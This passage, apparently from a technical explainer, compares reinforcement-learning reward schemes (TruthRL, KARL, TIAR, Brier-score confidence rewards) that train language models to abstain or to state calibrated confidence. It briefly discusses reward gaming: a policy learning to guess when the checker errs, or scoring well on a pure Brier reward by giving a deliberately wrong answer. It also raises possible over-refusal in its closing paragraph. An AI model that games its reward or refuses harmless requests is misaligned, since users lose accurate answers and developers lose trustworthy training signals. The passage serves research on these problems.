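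Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on CRAG with documents. As the reward rose, wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%, and abstentions rose from 15% to 24% to 34%. They recommend a reward of 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness" score. But that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth half a point instead, the policy trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2. The choice of reward therefore depends on what an abstention is worth to the user.

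Changing the penalty for errors can also move the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and gave wrong answers −λ, which puts the threshold at λ / (1 + λ). They trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult mathematics problems with several values of λ. The last two columns below give each model's score, in points per 100 problems, under two possible penalties for an error.

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
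|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors but lost one right answer in every 100 problems. Raising the penalty to 10 lost about 25 more right answers and avoided fewer than four further errors, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

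A developer can recover some of the answers lost to abstention by asking the model again when it abstains. A smaller model trained with λ = 1 solved 77.5% of logic puzzles on the first try, and 92.5% when Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again after each abstention.

### When the policy abstains on everything

Llama-3.1-8B also stopped answering, as Granite had. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained it with TruthRL's three rewards on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Abstentions rose quickly in the first steps while accuracy fell. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model came to abstain every time. Learning stops when this happens, because every response in a group earns the same reward and all the advantages are zero.

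Gao and colleagues traced the problem to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Early in training, these were the most common groups that mixed abstentions with attempts. Suppose a group has seven wrong dates and one "I don't know". The abstention's advantage is +2.65 and each wrong date's is −0.38. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, these numbers are the same whether the reward for abstaining is 0 or −0.9, as long as it is higher than the reward for an error. Lowering the abstention reward therefore doesn't weaken the push toward abstaining in these groups. The policy learns to say "I don't know" in general before it learns which questions it could answer.

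A policy can recover from this collapse. In the puzzle experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, the policy trained with λ = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles at step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the policy abstained on everything and never recovered.

KARL's reward depends on whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1, and abstentions and errors both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use the ordinary two-valued reward, under which a group containing only errors and abstentions produces no update. In the second, every question uses KARL's reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

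Both halves of the first stage matter. When Gao and colleagues used only the two-valued reward there, abstentions disappeared, and the second stage couldn't bring them back because the model no longer produced any to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with open-ended mathematics, where Granite almost never abstained before training and never did afterwards. They got it to abstain by first training it to imitate data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". It then got 35% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Without that step it got 66% right and 34% wrong, which is better unless a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

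The next table covers Natural Questions. The "preference pairs" row gives results for a DPO model trained on comparisons among right answers, abstentions and errors.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% / 55% / 6% | 23% / 45% / 33% |
| Preference pairs | 29% / 41% / 31% | 25% / 32% / 43% |
| Two-valued reward | 56% / 44% / 0% | 37% / 63% / 0% |
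| Three-valued reward | 35% / 12% / 54% | 12% / 5% / 83% |
| KARL | 43% / 17% / 41% | 26% / 24% / 50% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL achieves the best balance, using a reliability score that penalizes both too many errors and too few answers. Scoring with a fixed penalty per error gives a less clear result. For Llama, KARL scores higher than the plain three-valued reward only if the penalty is less than about 1.5 times the credit for a right answer. For Qwen the limit is about 0.75 times, so the plain reward scores higher even when the penalty equals the credit, despite its 83% abstention rate.

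KARL's reward explains much of this. If even one answer in a group of eight is right, KARL punishes abstention as severely as an error, so it encourages the policy to guess on questions it gets right one time in eight. KARL prevents the collapse, but it also lowers the threshold for answering. For questions about medical doses, a developer would want to prevent the collapse without lowering that threshold.

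### Adjusting for difficulty

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the group to judge how hard a question is, but more gradually. It keeps the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and computes the advantages as usual. It then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right.

Suppose a group of eight has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Each abstention starts with an advantage of 0.71. Since p̂ is 1/6, the method adds 0.67, for a total of 1.37. If five answers were right and one wrong, the total would be −1.37.

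Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward instead of the advantage. On hard questions this raised the group's average reward, which reduced the advantage of the rare correct answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adjusting the abstentions' advantages after they are calculated leaves the updates from other answers unchanged.

The method's adjustment changes sign at p̂ = 0.5, exactly where the original advantage does. It therefore pushes harder in the same direction without moving TruthRL's fixed threshold, although they present the method as a solution to that threshold. It also adds a full point to abstentions in groups with no right answer, which Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. No collapse occurred in the 20 training steps, though longer training would be a better test.

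The evaluation used AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets covering six kinds of question on which a model should abstain. Its main measure, F1, is high only if a model abstains on most of the questions it should and few of the others. The table gives F1 on one dataset of each kind. The DPO models learned from pairs in which "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer to a question beyond the model's knowledge.

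| Reason to abstain | Llama: DPO | Llama: TruthRL | Llama: TIAR | Qwen3-8B: DPO | Qwen3-8B: TruthRL | Qwen3-8B: TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 93.9 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| Unclear intent | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Outdated information | 72.1 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Missing context | 75.5 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
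| False premise | 58.0 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| Subjective question | 74.6 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

TIAR's advantage over TruthRL is unproven. Pan and colleagues report that TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but that count includes ties and categories where it led with only one of the two models. Across the whole benchmark, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 subsets with Llama. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good more than a third of the time, and each result comes from a single training run.

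On these datasets, training on pairs with DPO came within a few points of training on explicit rewards. On Natural Questions it did much worse, and Llama gave wrong answers 41% of the time, compared with 12% under the three-valued reward. One difference is that developers usually build the pairs once, before training, whereas the rewards apply to whatever the policy writes as it changes. Neither study isolates this difference, so neither shows how much of the gap is due to the comparison format.

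### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention is all or nothing. A policy could instead give its answer with a stated confidence, and whoever uses it could decide how much confidence is enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a policy to do this with the reward

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)².

Here q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. If the true chance of being right is p, the average squared term is

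p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right-hand side depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so stating the true probability gives the highest average reward. For a date with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The PPO-C correction of Leng and colleagues gives no incentive to state the true probability.

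The outcome term keeps the policy from being rewarded for deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier term alone, a policy could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. With both terms, a policy that accurately states its probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best with the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, lack this property. If that score replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 20% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 20% would earn −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

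Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions. Each question came with passages, but the researchers sometimes removed the ones needed to answer it.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Two-valued reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
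| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. The policy also gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after two-valued training. Asking the model from two-valued training to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

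On unfamiliar datasets, though, the confidence was still off by 21 points on average. A developer who shows only answers above 90% confidence would let through many that are less reliable than their stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained to abstain under a particular penalty for errors scored higher than a confidence-trained model with a threshold, especially when the penalty was large. However, the developer doesn't need to know the penalty before training the confidence-trained model. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adjust to a penalty given in the prompt. It adjusted in the right direction, but too weakly to match models trained for a single penalty.

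### What a checker can't supply

All of these methods need a way to tell whether an answer is right, which is easy for a date but much harder for advice or a long text. Suppose a biography contains 30 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is about 40%. If one false claim makes the whole biography wrong, TruthRL's rewards would teach the policy not to write it. A grader could score each claim separately, but someone would have to decide how much each error matters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes are too coarse for long answers.

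The checker can also be wrong. AbstentionBench's AI judge agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time. If a judge accepts one in ten wrong answers during training, a guess with a 45% chance of being right will earn a reward slightly more than half the time, and the policy will learn to guess.

Even a perfect checker can't measure how bad an error is. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match each penalty to real harm, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the people using it. Choosing rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer is a judgement that one right answer makes up for one wrong one. People can supply a better value for the penalty, for instance by comparing two assistants' records over a batch of questions.

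These rewards also don't teach a policy when to refuse. A policy that knows how to break into a neighbour's email account can probably give correct instructions, so a reward for correctness favours giving them. AbstentionBench's six kinds of question don't include harmful requests, and none of these experiments measured refusals of harmful requests or over-refusal. Learning to say "I don't know" could leave a policy's refusals unchanged, or make it decline more requests of every kind. A developer who adds an abstention reward should therefore test separately how the model responds to harmful requests and to harmless ones that resemble them.
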